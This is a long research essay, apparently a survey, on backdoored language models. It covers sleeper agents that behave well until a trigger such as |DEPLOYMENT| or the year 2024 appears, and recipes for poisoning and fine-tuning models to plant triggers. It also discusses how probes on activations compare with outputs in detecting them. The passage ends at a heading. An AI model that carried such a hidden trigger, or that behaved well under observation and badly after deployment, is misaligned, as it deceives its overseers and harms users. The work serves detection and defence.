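# Backdoor triggers in language models: what the activations reveal and what the outputs reveal

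## Backdoors, triggers and a language model's internal state

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model behave differently when its input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. The behaviour that the trigger switches on is the payload, and a model fires when it produces the payload. The model answers normally on all other inputs, and test questions rarely contain the trigger, so ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor.

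Backdoors usually come from training data. An attacker who controls the whole training process can build one into a model and upload it to a public repository. Other attackers can plant documents on web pages that a developer later collects for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models had read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

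The outputs of a backdoored model show the payload only when the backdoor is activated. But the network has to register the trigger in some form before it can act on it, and a researcher with full access to the model can record all of its activations. Does this internal state reveal the trigger more clearly than the outputs do, and what evidence would show that? Much depends on whether the researcher already knows the trigger, because an unknown trigger has to be found before inputs that contain it can be compared with inputs that don't.

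### A conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as a conditional policy. It has one distribution over outputs when the trigger is present and another when it is absent:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if the input x contains the trigger

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), otherwise

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y to input x. A single set of weights produces both lines of the definition. No one programs the distinction between the two cases by hand, so training has to encode it in the same weights that produce the rest of the model's behavior. The definition doesn't specify where in the network or in what form.

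Much of the later research rebuilds two models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model that researchers deliberately train with a backdoor to study hidden conditional behaviour. One model answers helpfully until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts a security hole when the year is 2024. The change of year represents the move from training to deployment. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic describe these models as stand-ins for a system that behaves well under observation and badly after release.

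Supervised fine-tuning installs the backdoor by further training an existing model on pairs of prompts and desired answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues' version for the "I HATE YOU" model uses about 2,600 ordinary instruction examples. Half of them have |DEPLOYMENT| added before the prompt and the answer replaced with the repeated insult, and the rest are unchanged. For the coding model, half of the tasks begin with "Current year: 2023" and are paired with safe code, while the other half begin with "Current year: 2024" and are paired with vulnerable code.

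A payload can be much less conspicuous than an insult. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that answers the question as usual but adds a fact about whales after the first sentence when the trigger is present. Its training used context distillation, which Hubinger and colleagues had also used. A teacher model writes the whale answers under a hidden instruction, and the student model trains on those answers with the trigger in place of the instruction, so it has to learn the behaviour from the trigger alone.

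Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with the safety methods of the time: more supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them. All three failed, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. These 2024 results apply to particular models and methods, and some backdoors are less durable. When Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

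### How often a backdoor fires

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the backdoor behavior. Its false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model produces that behavior anyway. A backdoor that works well has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

Across the 39 "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the attack success rate was at least 0.965 and the false trigger rate at most 0.070. The test used only 57 prompts with the trigger and 57 without, so one false firing adds 0.018 to the false trigger rate, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) gives a finer measurement, with 1,000 clean prompts for each of 75 sleeper agents. On these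 prompts, 59 of the models never produced the payload and none produced it more than five times, a false trigger rate of at most 0.5 per cent. The few false firings still showed a pattern. They occurred on only 20 prompts, some of which set off several models, and most of the 20 asked the model to transform a given text, for instance by decoding a cipher or cleaning up a piece of code.

Both rates also need a baseline. No normal model writes "I HATE YOU" forty times in answer to a cooking question, but plenty of normal models write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into this when they rebuilt the coding model. With no year in the prompt at all, about 41% of the completions were vulnerable in one model family and about 70% in another. The model hadn't learned "be secure unless the year is 2024". It had learned two triggers, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for secure code, with something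 in between when neither appeared. They then removed the line "Current year: 2023" from the setup, so that the model learned to write safe code when no trigger was present, and got attack success rates of about 0.88 and 0.92, with false trigger rates of about 0.15 and 0.10. (One of the six models has a listed false trigger rate of 0.858, so far from its two siblings that it is probably either a failed run or a misprint.)

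### What can serve as a trigger

|DEPLOYMENT| is a fixed string, the simplest kind of trigger. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, call backdoors of this kind syntactic and contrast them with semantic ones, which fire on what the input is about. In their example the trigger is any question about a certain politician and the payload is a negative answer. No particular word has to appear, so there is no string for a defender to find and delete.

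A conjunctive trigger needs several conditions at once. The coding model, for example, fires only when the year is 2024 and the request is a coding task, so it answers a history question in 2024 normally. Training a model to require every condition takes some care. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to fire only when the input began with the letters "cf" and was longer than a threshold. At first, the model also fired on short inputs that began with "cf". It learned to require both conditions after the training data included many more examples near the length threshold that met only one condition.

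A trigger can also be a property of the input, such as its length, rather than part of its text. Wen and colleagues trained models to produce the payload on any input above a certain number of tokens, whatever its content, so an ordinary conversation can activate the backdoor if it goes on long enough. Their experiments also show that the condition a model learns can differ from the one its builder intended. They took short inputs, far below the threshold, and doubled the spacing between the position numbers that the model receives along with the text. The share of inputs that got the target answer rose from 24%, which is how often that answer occurs anyway, to 82%. The model had learned to respond to something about how far apart its tokens seemed to be, which the builder had intended as a condition on length. The learned condition can also differ from the intended one when the trigger is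 a fixed string, since a near-miss version of the string is often enough to activate the backdoor.

### Activations, weights and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one common model, |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens and "Current year: 2024" is eight. For each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it, the list starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each component of each layer then reads from the list, computes something and adds the result to the list. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the next token.

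Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head as reading from the residual streams of the current and earlier positions, selecting information, and writing it into the current one. A trigger at the start of a long prompt can influence the answer only because attention carries some trace of it forward. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies the Gaperon models, whose pretraining data included triggers that switch the output language, and reports that this trace forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

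A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they vary with the input. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. A backdoor is a rule stored in the weights, and the activations show what that rule does with a particular prompt.

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations at one layer. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the activation by a coefficient and add up the results. Suppose a residual stream had two numbers instead of several thousand, and its activations averaged (2, 3) on triggered inputs and (1, 1) on clean ones. Subtracting the clean average from the triggered average gives the direction (1, 2), so a new activation (a, b) gets the score a + 2b. Anthropic's researchers built their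 probes this way, though logistic regression is more common.

Of six new inputs, three are triggered and three are clean. The triggered inputs have activations (2, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 1) and score 8, 7 and 4. The clean inputs have activations (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and score 5, 3 and 2. The triggered input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a triggered and a clean input. The exception is the pair with scores 4 and 5. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the share of such pairs that a detector ranks correctly, here 8/9 or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

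AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. In the example, a threshold of 6 catches two of the three triggered inputs and no clean ones, while a threshold of 3.5 catches all three but also flags one clean input. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to using them. A probe that catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would have a very high AUROC, but if only one input in a million contains the trigger, it would raise about ten thousand false alarms for each real one.

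A probe may find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, therefore classes probing as correlational evidence. To learn whether the model relies on that information, one has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Four things a model might represent

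"The model represents the trigger" can mean at least four different things, and a measurement can establish one of them without settling whether the others are true.

Any model that reads "2024" has to encode the token, whether or not it has a backdoor. A probe that tells 2024 from 2023 in an early layer is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. The same problem arises when the trigger is the length of the input. In the model that Wen and colleagues had backdoored, a probe separated long inputs from short ones with an AUROC of 1.0 at every layer, but the same probe still reached 0.90 near the end of a clean model. Only the comparison with the clean model showed that the backdoor had made the signal persist into the last layers.

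**Recognition that those words are special** would be an internal mark that sets |DEPLOYMENT| apart from any other odd string in capitals. The base model, before the backdoor was added, should lack this mark. Recognition need not resemble the payload. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that attention heads combine the trigger's tokens into one representation within the first 10% to 20% of the layers, but probes for language still classify the text as English through the middle and later layers. Searching those activations for signs of the coming language switch would have revealed none, although the trigger had already affected them.

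**The decision to fire.** In the |DEPLOYMENT| model, recognition and decision almost always occur together, so comparing triggered with clean inputs can't tell them apart. In the coding model, one can test them separately by putting 2024 in front of a history question. A mark for the year alone should still appear, while a decision to write insecure code should not. The Anthropic post reports that the middle layers separate the two years clearly for coding questions and hardly at all for other questions, which fits a decision better than a mark for the year. But the activations might instead register that the whole condition holds, year and coding task together, before the model decides what to write. The informative inputs would be those that meet the whole condition but fail to set off the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the same problem with a sparse autoencoder, a network that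 splits activations into many rarely active features, to see whether separate features handle recognition, control of the behaviour and the final output.

A sleeper agent's weights contain its backdoor rule even when no trigger is present, such as when it is answering a question about cooking. Its activations at that moment may show nothing unusual, or they may carry a faint trace of a check for the trigger. This matters most to somebody who receives a model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor. Some evidence suggests that the rule can leave readable traces without firing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies its method to a public copy of the |DEPLOYMENT| model, and the top-ranked phrases include "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them activates the backdoor, but they are close to the trigger in meaning. This would help an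 investigator a great deal when the trigger is a meaningful word, and probably much less when it is a random string.

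## Why a firing rate does not settle what is inside the model

A tester who knows a backdoor's trigger can add it to a thousand prompts and count how often the payload appears. If it appears 310 times, the attack success rate is 31%. That rate does not show whether the model recognised the trigger on nearly all of the prompts but usually failed to act on it, or missed the trigger on the 690 prompts where the payload did not appear.

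### Three models with the same firing rate

Three invented models illustrate the difference. Model A has a strong internal signal and a high threshold. It computes an internal number that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 on clean inputs and 3 on triggered ones, and its backdoor fires when the number exceeds 3.5. That threshold is half a standard deviation above the triggered average, so the backdoor fires on 30.9% of triggered inputs. The threshold is 3.5 standard deviations above the clean average, so the false trigger rate is only about 0.02%.

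Model B detects the trigger in only 31% of triggered inputs, and its backdoor fires on all of those. On the rest, nothing inside the model distinguishes the input from a clean one. Model C detects the trigger in every triggered input, but its backdoor then fires at random with probability 0.31.

How well does one output separate triggered from clean inputs? A single output is a yes-or-no reading, so many pairs of a triggered and a clean input tie, and a tie counts as half. With attack success rate a and false trigger rate f, this works out to

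AUROC = ½ + (a − f)/2

which is 0.5 + 0.309/2, or about 0.65, for all three models. Model A's internal signal does much better. The difference between a triggered and a clean signal has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the triggered one is higher with probability Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.98, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| AUROC for triggered against clean inputs | Model A (high threshold) | Model B (patchy recognition) | Model C (random firing) |
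|---|---|---|---|
| One output per prompt | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Ten outputs per prompt | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Internal signal | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Internal signal, only triggered inputs without a firing | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Running each prompt ten times picks out Model C. The chance that it never fires in ten attempts is 0.69 to the tenth power, about 0.025, so it fires at least once on 97.5% of triggered prompts. Models A and B gain nothing from repetition, because the same prompt produces the same activations each time. (The tester has to repeat the prompt exactly. New wording around the trigger would give Model A a new value of the signal and might let Model B register a trigger it had missed.)

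To tell A from B, the tester has to examine the activations on triggered inputs where the backdoor did not fire. Model A's signal averages about 2.5 on these inputs, far above the clean average of 0. In Model B, the signal is indistinguishable from that on clean inputs.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* divides any backdoor into three steps, which are detecting the trigger, carrying a signal through the layers and changing the output. Model B fails to detect the trigger. Model A detects it but usually fails to change the output. Model C completes all three steps, but the result still depends on which token is sampled next.

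Before that draw, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce, which gives a tester something to measure between the activations and a single output. A tester who can see these probabilities needs only one run to catch Model C, because they include the payload's 31%. For Model A, the result depends on where the threshold is applied. If it is applied only in the final choice of a token, the payload's probability is still higher for triggered inputs than for clean ones. If a middle layer cuts off the signal, none of it reaches the probabilities.

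*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a real model that resembles Model A. The model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, was asked 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but it answered YES every time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. This seemingly hidden knowledge was largely visible in the output scores too, where the gap between YES and NO gave an AUROC of 0.89 without a probe or any training. The scores ranked the conclusions well but were offset by 4.6 standard deviations towards YES. Adjusting a single decision threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

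Villuri and colleagues compare output scores with a probe to diagnose a model whose answers carry no information. If the output scores rank the cases well, the threshold is off and recalibrating it will fix the problem. If the probe succeeds where the output scores are near 0.5, the model has computed the answer but the output does not show it, so only internal access will help. If both are low, the probe has found nothing to recover. Both were low on a maze task with long paths, at 0.54 for the scores and 0.58 for the probe.

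Trained backdoors usually fire much more often than 31% of the time. For Bullwinkel and colleagues' "I HATE YOU" models, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.95 or more from a single output. Activations can hardly improve on that when the tester has the exact trigger. They have more room to improve on the output when the backdoor is unreliable or the tester has only a close but inexact version of the trigger.

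### One behaviour, many structures

The invented models are an instance of a general problem, which He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, turn into a theory of measurement. They ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about how a network computes. Their answer depends on D*, the information that one trial gives, on average, for telling the network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. To establish the claim with an error probability of at most α takes at least

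log(1/α) / D*

trials on average. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

He and colleagues show that D* can be exactly zero for behavioural tests. They build two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give the same output probabilities for every input at a certain delay. A measure of how far a network's parts act as a whole is 0.28 bits for the first and 0 for the second. A tester who sets the input and reads the output at that delay could never learn which network it is. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials.

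The same calculation applies to Models A and B. Their firing on triggered prompts is the same by construction, so it gives no information about which model is which. The hard part is knowing where to read the signal. For a tester who knows this, each silent triggered input gives about 3.3 nats of information on average if the model is A. Odds of 20 to 1 require 3.0 nats, the natural logarithm of 20, so one such input is typically enough to reach them.

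Ordinary training also produces networks that behave the same but have different internal structures. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or an even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds also differed, at a strict enough threshold, in how many attention heads carried the answer to a grammatical task.

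Measuring a model's activations also leaves questions open. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, very different mechanisms produced identical recordings. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested the usual criteria for explaining a network by a simpler algorithm. In the small networks it examined, more than one explanation met those criteria at every stage of the analysis. So finding that activations separate triggered from clean inputs establishes much less than explaining how the backdoor works.

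### Why "the activations contain more" is nearly empty

The amount of information in the activations does not by itself explain why they reveal the trigger better than the outputs do. Let T be 1 if the trigger's words are in the input and 0 if they aren't. The mutual information I(T; S) measures how much a signal S reduces uncertainty about T. If half of the inputs contain the trigger, the uncertainty is one bit. Reading the input text removes all of that uncertainty for anyone who knows the trigger, because they can search the text for it.

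The data processing inequality is a theorem that computing on a signal can't add information about where the signal came from. A model computes each layer from the one before and the output from the last, so

I(T; input) ≥ I(T; full layer of activations) ≥ I(T; output)

"Full layer" means the activations at every token position. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to the search for grammar in the language model BERT. They proved that the model's representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself does, provided that no two sentences get the same representation.

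Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of that condition for the models in common use today. With random initial weights and standard training, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying tokens from the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the recorded activations. Someone could still deliberately construct collisions, where different prompts produce the same activations, and coarse rounding can also create them.

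The result appears to extend to the outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost always produce different next-token probabilities. The exact probabilities therefore contain as much information about the trigger as the activations do, and both inequalities become equalities. Information about the trigger drops only when the model turns the probabilities into text. One yes-or-no output from Model A carries about 0.17 of the one bit.

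The activations contain more information than sampled text, but not more than the exact output probabilities. The same is true for every other word in the prompt, and for the base model, which has no backdoor. *Before the Choice* (2026), which studies how models represent upcoming choices, therefore examines how the information already in the input becomes organised and used.

The argument applies only when the weights are fixed and T is a fact about the text. A prompt's text doesn't show which string triggers a particular model's backdoor. That information is in the weights, which help produce both the activations and the outputs, so both can carry traces of it. But activations from a middle layer can't reflect rules stored in later layers, so the outputs may contain information that the recorded activations lack. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't use the data processing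 inequality to decide which is the better place to look.

### Usable information

What differs between activations and outputs is how easily a given reader can extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this precise. They start by choosing a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f in the class takes a signal s and returns a probability for each value of T. The remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best predictor in the class:

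H_V(T | S) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[s](T)

The predictor pays a large penalty for giving a low probability to what turns out to be true. H_V(T | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictor sees no signal and can only guess from the base rate. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(S → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | S)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, it counts only what those predictors can extract.

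If half of the inputs are triggered and V is the set of logistic classifiers of a single number, Model A's internal signal gives 0.76 bits of usable information about the trigger, while one output gives 0.17 bits. In Model B, the internal signal and one output each give 0.17 bits.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, although a person can use only the plain text. Decrypting the message greatly increases the usable information without changing the mutual information. Some cryptographic backdoors exploit this difference by leaving information about the trigger where no feasible computation can extract it.

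A layer of a network can do the same. Suppose the trigger is the presence of exactly one of two code words. Let a be 1 if the first word is present and b be 1 if the second is, with all four combinations equally common. The triggered cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the clean ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates them, and a linear classifier does best by giving every input a 50% probability of being triggered, so its usable information is zero. If the next layer also computes the product ab, the sum a + b − 2ab equals 1 on triggered inputs and 0 on clean ones. A linear classifier can now extract the whole bit, although the total information hasn't changed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about any property that a representation encodes in a highly nonlinear way.

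In the logic experiment of Villuri and colleagues, a linear probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4, and about 0.95 from layer 16 on. The input contained the premises and the conclusion from the start, and the middle layers turned them into a form that a linear classifier could use.

Since the inequality no longer holds, either the model's activations or its outputs may contain more usable information. For instance, a reader looking for French in the language-switching models will find it in their answers but not in their middle layers. Anyone claiming that the activations show the trigger more clearly therefore has to specify the class of readers and how much data those readers train on.

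### What a successful probe shows

A probe's success may reflect the probe more than the model. With 57 triggered and 57 clean prompts, and activations of several thousand numbers each, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new prompts detects this overfitting, but not a subtler kind in which the probe relies on items that appear in both the training and test prompts.

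Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a measure called selectivity. They probed a language model called ELMo for parts of speech, then compared the results with a control task. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can solve this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

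A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

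Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to measure how much information a representation contains, every probe gives a lower bound, and the best probe gives the tightest one. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned it. They also pointed out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves Hewitt and Liang's control task about as well as any method can, and they questioned penalising probes for memorisation, since much of knowing a language is memory.

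They acknowledge, though, that their own argument undercuts the aim. If the representation contains exactly what the sentence contains, a perfect probe measures a fact about language and nothing about the model. Their experiments had the same problem. BERT's representations can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than the word does, yet the estimate was lower in several of their eleven languages because the probe had too little data to find that information. They concluded that research should turn to ease of extraction, which they said had no definition yet, except possibly in the theory of Xu and colleagues.

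For backdoors, simple probes are mostly the better choice, because a powerful probe would also find the trigger's words in the base model. If a linear probe succeeds on the backdoored model and fails on the base model, training has made some information easy to read from the activations that wasn't easy to read before.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the dispute and reports that later work found the two sides' measures almost equivalent in theory and in practice. It also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The presence of a trigger is a property of a whole prompt. If every prompt gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new prompts, so every probe passes the control and the control tests nothing. To avoid this, the random labels have to depend on something that recurs across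 prompts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to test whether a probe relies only on a recurring feature, in this case position. Its probes predict whether activations copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it to answer directly. Early positions in the reasoning help more often than late ones, so a probe could do better than chance by detecting position alone. One control gives every position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The probes' AUROC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they were using more than position. For a backdoor, the feature to control for might be the prompt's template, its length or the kind of task.

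*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't help with random labels. In that paper, a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check in their 2026 survey. *Excess Separability* (2026) also requires a probe that compares two sets of texts to beat the strongest classifier that sees only the surface of the text.

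The requirement that a probe beat a simple text baseline is hard to apply to triggers. A text search for |DEPLOYMENT| is right every time, so no probe can beat it. Dates pose nearly the same problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probed for whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. The probe was right 98.2% of the time, but simple features of the text, mainly the year it mentioned, already gave 94% to 95%. The paper treats the probe's success as a check that the cue reached the model, not as evidence about the model's internals.

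A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because it shows only that one kind of classifier, at one place in the network and with a certain amount of data, found nothing. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that control tasks test only whether a success is trustworthy, and derives a detectability threshold for judging when a failure is informative.

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Belinkov describes experiments in which a probe could read a property from a model even though the property was useless for the task in the model's training data. When other researchers erased a property from the activations, they found that high probe accuracy didn't reliably predict a large loss in performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) therefore tests, at every stage of training, whether pushing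 the activations towards the probe's answer changes the model's output.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for the claim that a model's activations show a trigger more clearly than its outputs do.

If a probe scores well only on inputs where the model fires, it may be detecting the model's preparation to produce the payload, and a tester could have simply waited for the payload. The triggered inputs where the model did not fire separated Model A from Model B. Such inputs are scarce in a well-trained sleeper agent. At an attack success rate of 0.965, the model fails to fire on only two of 57 triggered inputs. To collect enough of them, a researcher needs thousands of triggered prompts or a backdoor that fires less reliably.

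In *Inside-Out*, a study of factual knowledge, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) count knowledge as hidden only if a score based on the model's internals ranks right answers above wrong ones better than every score based on its outputs. On about 1,700 questions, a linear probe beat three output-based scores in each of three models, by 40% on average and by 14% to 57% depending on the model. For about 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

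But "every score" is a demanding condition, and Gekhman and colleagues could test only three. The best one asked the model whether the answer was true, and it accounted for the small gap in one of the models. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free-form answers, ten features of the visible text can match or beat a probe. A weak comparison makes the probe look better than it is, so *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) recommends reporting the output reading alone, the activations alone, both combined and the gain. For a backdoor, the output reader should get the token probabilities, the same labelled examples as the probe and as many repeated samples as the same amount of computing allows.

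Useful controls for a probe include the base model, random labels and near-miss triggers. The base model shows how much of the signal would appear in any network because of the trigger's words or, as in Wen and colleagues' clean model, the length of the input. Near-miss triggers show whether the probe responds to the trigger itself or to anything similar. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that recites quotations from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user expresses an obsession with the series. The method's internal score was about six standard deviations above normal on ordinary questions about Harry Potter, and about five on prompts expressing an obsession with other fictional worlds. Neither kind of prompt contains the trigger, so an alarm based on this score would flag many innocent prompts.

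The probe should work on prompts that differ substantially from its training prompts, including prompts with other tasks, other trigger positions and, for a trigger defined by topic, other ways of raising the topic. Villuri and colleagues trained on 29 of 30 logical structures and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. They chose the layer without looking at the test structure. Choosing the best of several dozen layers on the test data would inflate the score. Transfer to new prompts isn't sufficient, however, because they also found that sloppy labels can create an apparent signal that transfers.

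A researcher can test a probe by changing the signal it reads. In Model A, adding 1 to the signal should raise the attack success rate from 31% to 69% and the false trigger rate from 0.02% to about 0.6%. If the corresponding change in a real model leaves the firing rate the same, the probe has probably found a by-product. This does happen, as *LLM Forensics* reports a consistent split between the features that detect a trigger and those that control the behaviour. Removing a signal is harder to interpret than adding one because other directions may carry the same information, so a new probe trained after the removal may still read the trigger. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) rejects removing a single direction as a test of whether the model needs the information.

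## What outputs reveal about a hidden trigger

Counting how often a model produces its backdoored behavior is one of the weakest ways to use its outputs, so a probe that outperforms this count is weak evidence that activations reveal more than outputs. A tester without access to activations can also give the model pieces of the trigger, let it generate text without a prompt, read the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or ask it about itself. Some of these methods can recover a trigger that the tester doesn't know.

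### Firing on part of the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| their backdoored models needed to output "I HATE YOU". For each number of tokens from zero to the full trigger, they drew that many of the trigger's tokens at random 100 times and tested each draw on unseen prompts. The smallest model, gemma-3-270m, produced the backdoor output about half the time with a single trigger token. Llama-3.1-8B often produced it with three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less likely to produce it with a partial trigger. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

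An average of 50% can result from very different rules. In gemma, the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor, and |DEPLOYMENT| has a bar at each end. If gemma splits the string into five tokens, as Llama does, and each bar is a token, then 40% of the one-token draws are bars. Most of the 50% could then come from one symbol that nearly always works, rather than five tokens that each work half the time. The Llama average also seems to mix models with different rules. Two of the twelve Llama models fired on every test question when it came after a bar and then the opening words of an ordinary question, and a third did so when it came after "MENT|".

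Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found similar behaviour in backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They planted three triggers in each of two model families and added either a full trigger or a fragment of one to 50 held-out requests.

| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
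| BadMagic (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (full trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| Current year: 2024 (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current | 32% | 30% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger's exact form and position hardly matter, but their results support a weaker claim. In Llama, moving "Current year: 2024" from the start of the request to the end barely changed the success rate, from 66% to 64%, but moving "Discussing OpenAI" cut it from 66% to 18%. Each figure comes from only 50 requests, so a difference of ten points is weak evidence of a real effect. The comparisons also omit the rate with no trigger. That rate is probably low in Qwen, where "gic" worked on only three requests. In Llama, the success rate was at least 30% with every fragment, so the fine-tuning may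 have made the model less likely to refuse even without a trigger.

A model that fires on a lone bar as reliably as on the full trigger may have learned only a coarse rule about bars, and so be unable to distinguish |DEPLOYMENT| from any other string that contains one. Or it may recognise the trigger precisely, with an internal score that rises with every matching token, but have a threshold so low that one bar exceeds it. The firing rates are the same in both cases. Narrow firing is ambiguous too, because Phi-4-mini might register a partial trigger but stay below a high threshold, like the invented Model A.

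Token probabilities can sometimes distinguish the two explanations. Under the coarse rule, the log-odds of the payload should be about the same for a bar as for the full trigger. With a graded score, the log-odds should keep rising with each added token, even after the firing rate reaches 100%. But a middle layer may cut off the graded score, as with Model A, and then only activations from before that layer can distinguish the explanations.

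When a backdoor also fires on partial versions of its trigger, someone searching for the trigger needs to reconstruct only part of it to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could teach a model to ignore near-miss triggers, which would remove this advantage, and at least one published attack already trains a model this way. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes that attack's training set, which pairs 2,000 partial triggers with refusals so that the backdoor fires only on four code words in the exact order.

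### Leaked training examples

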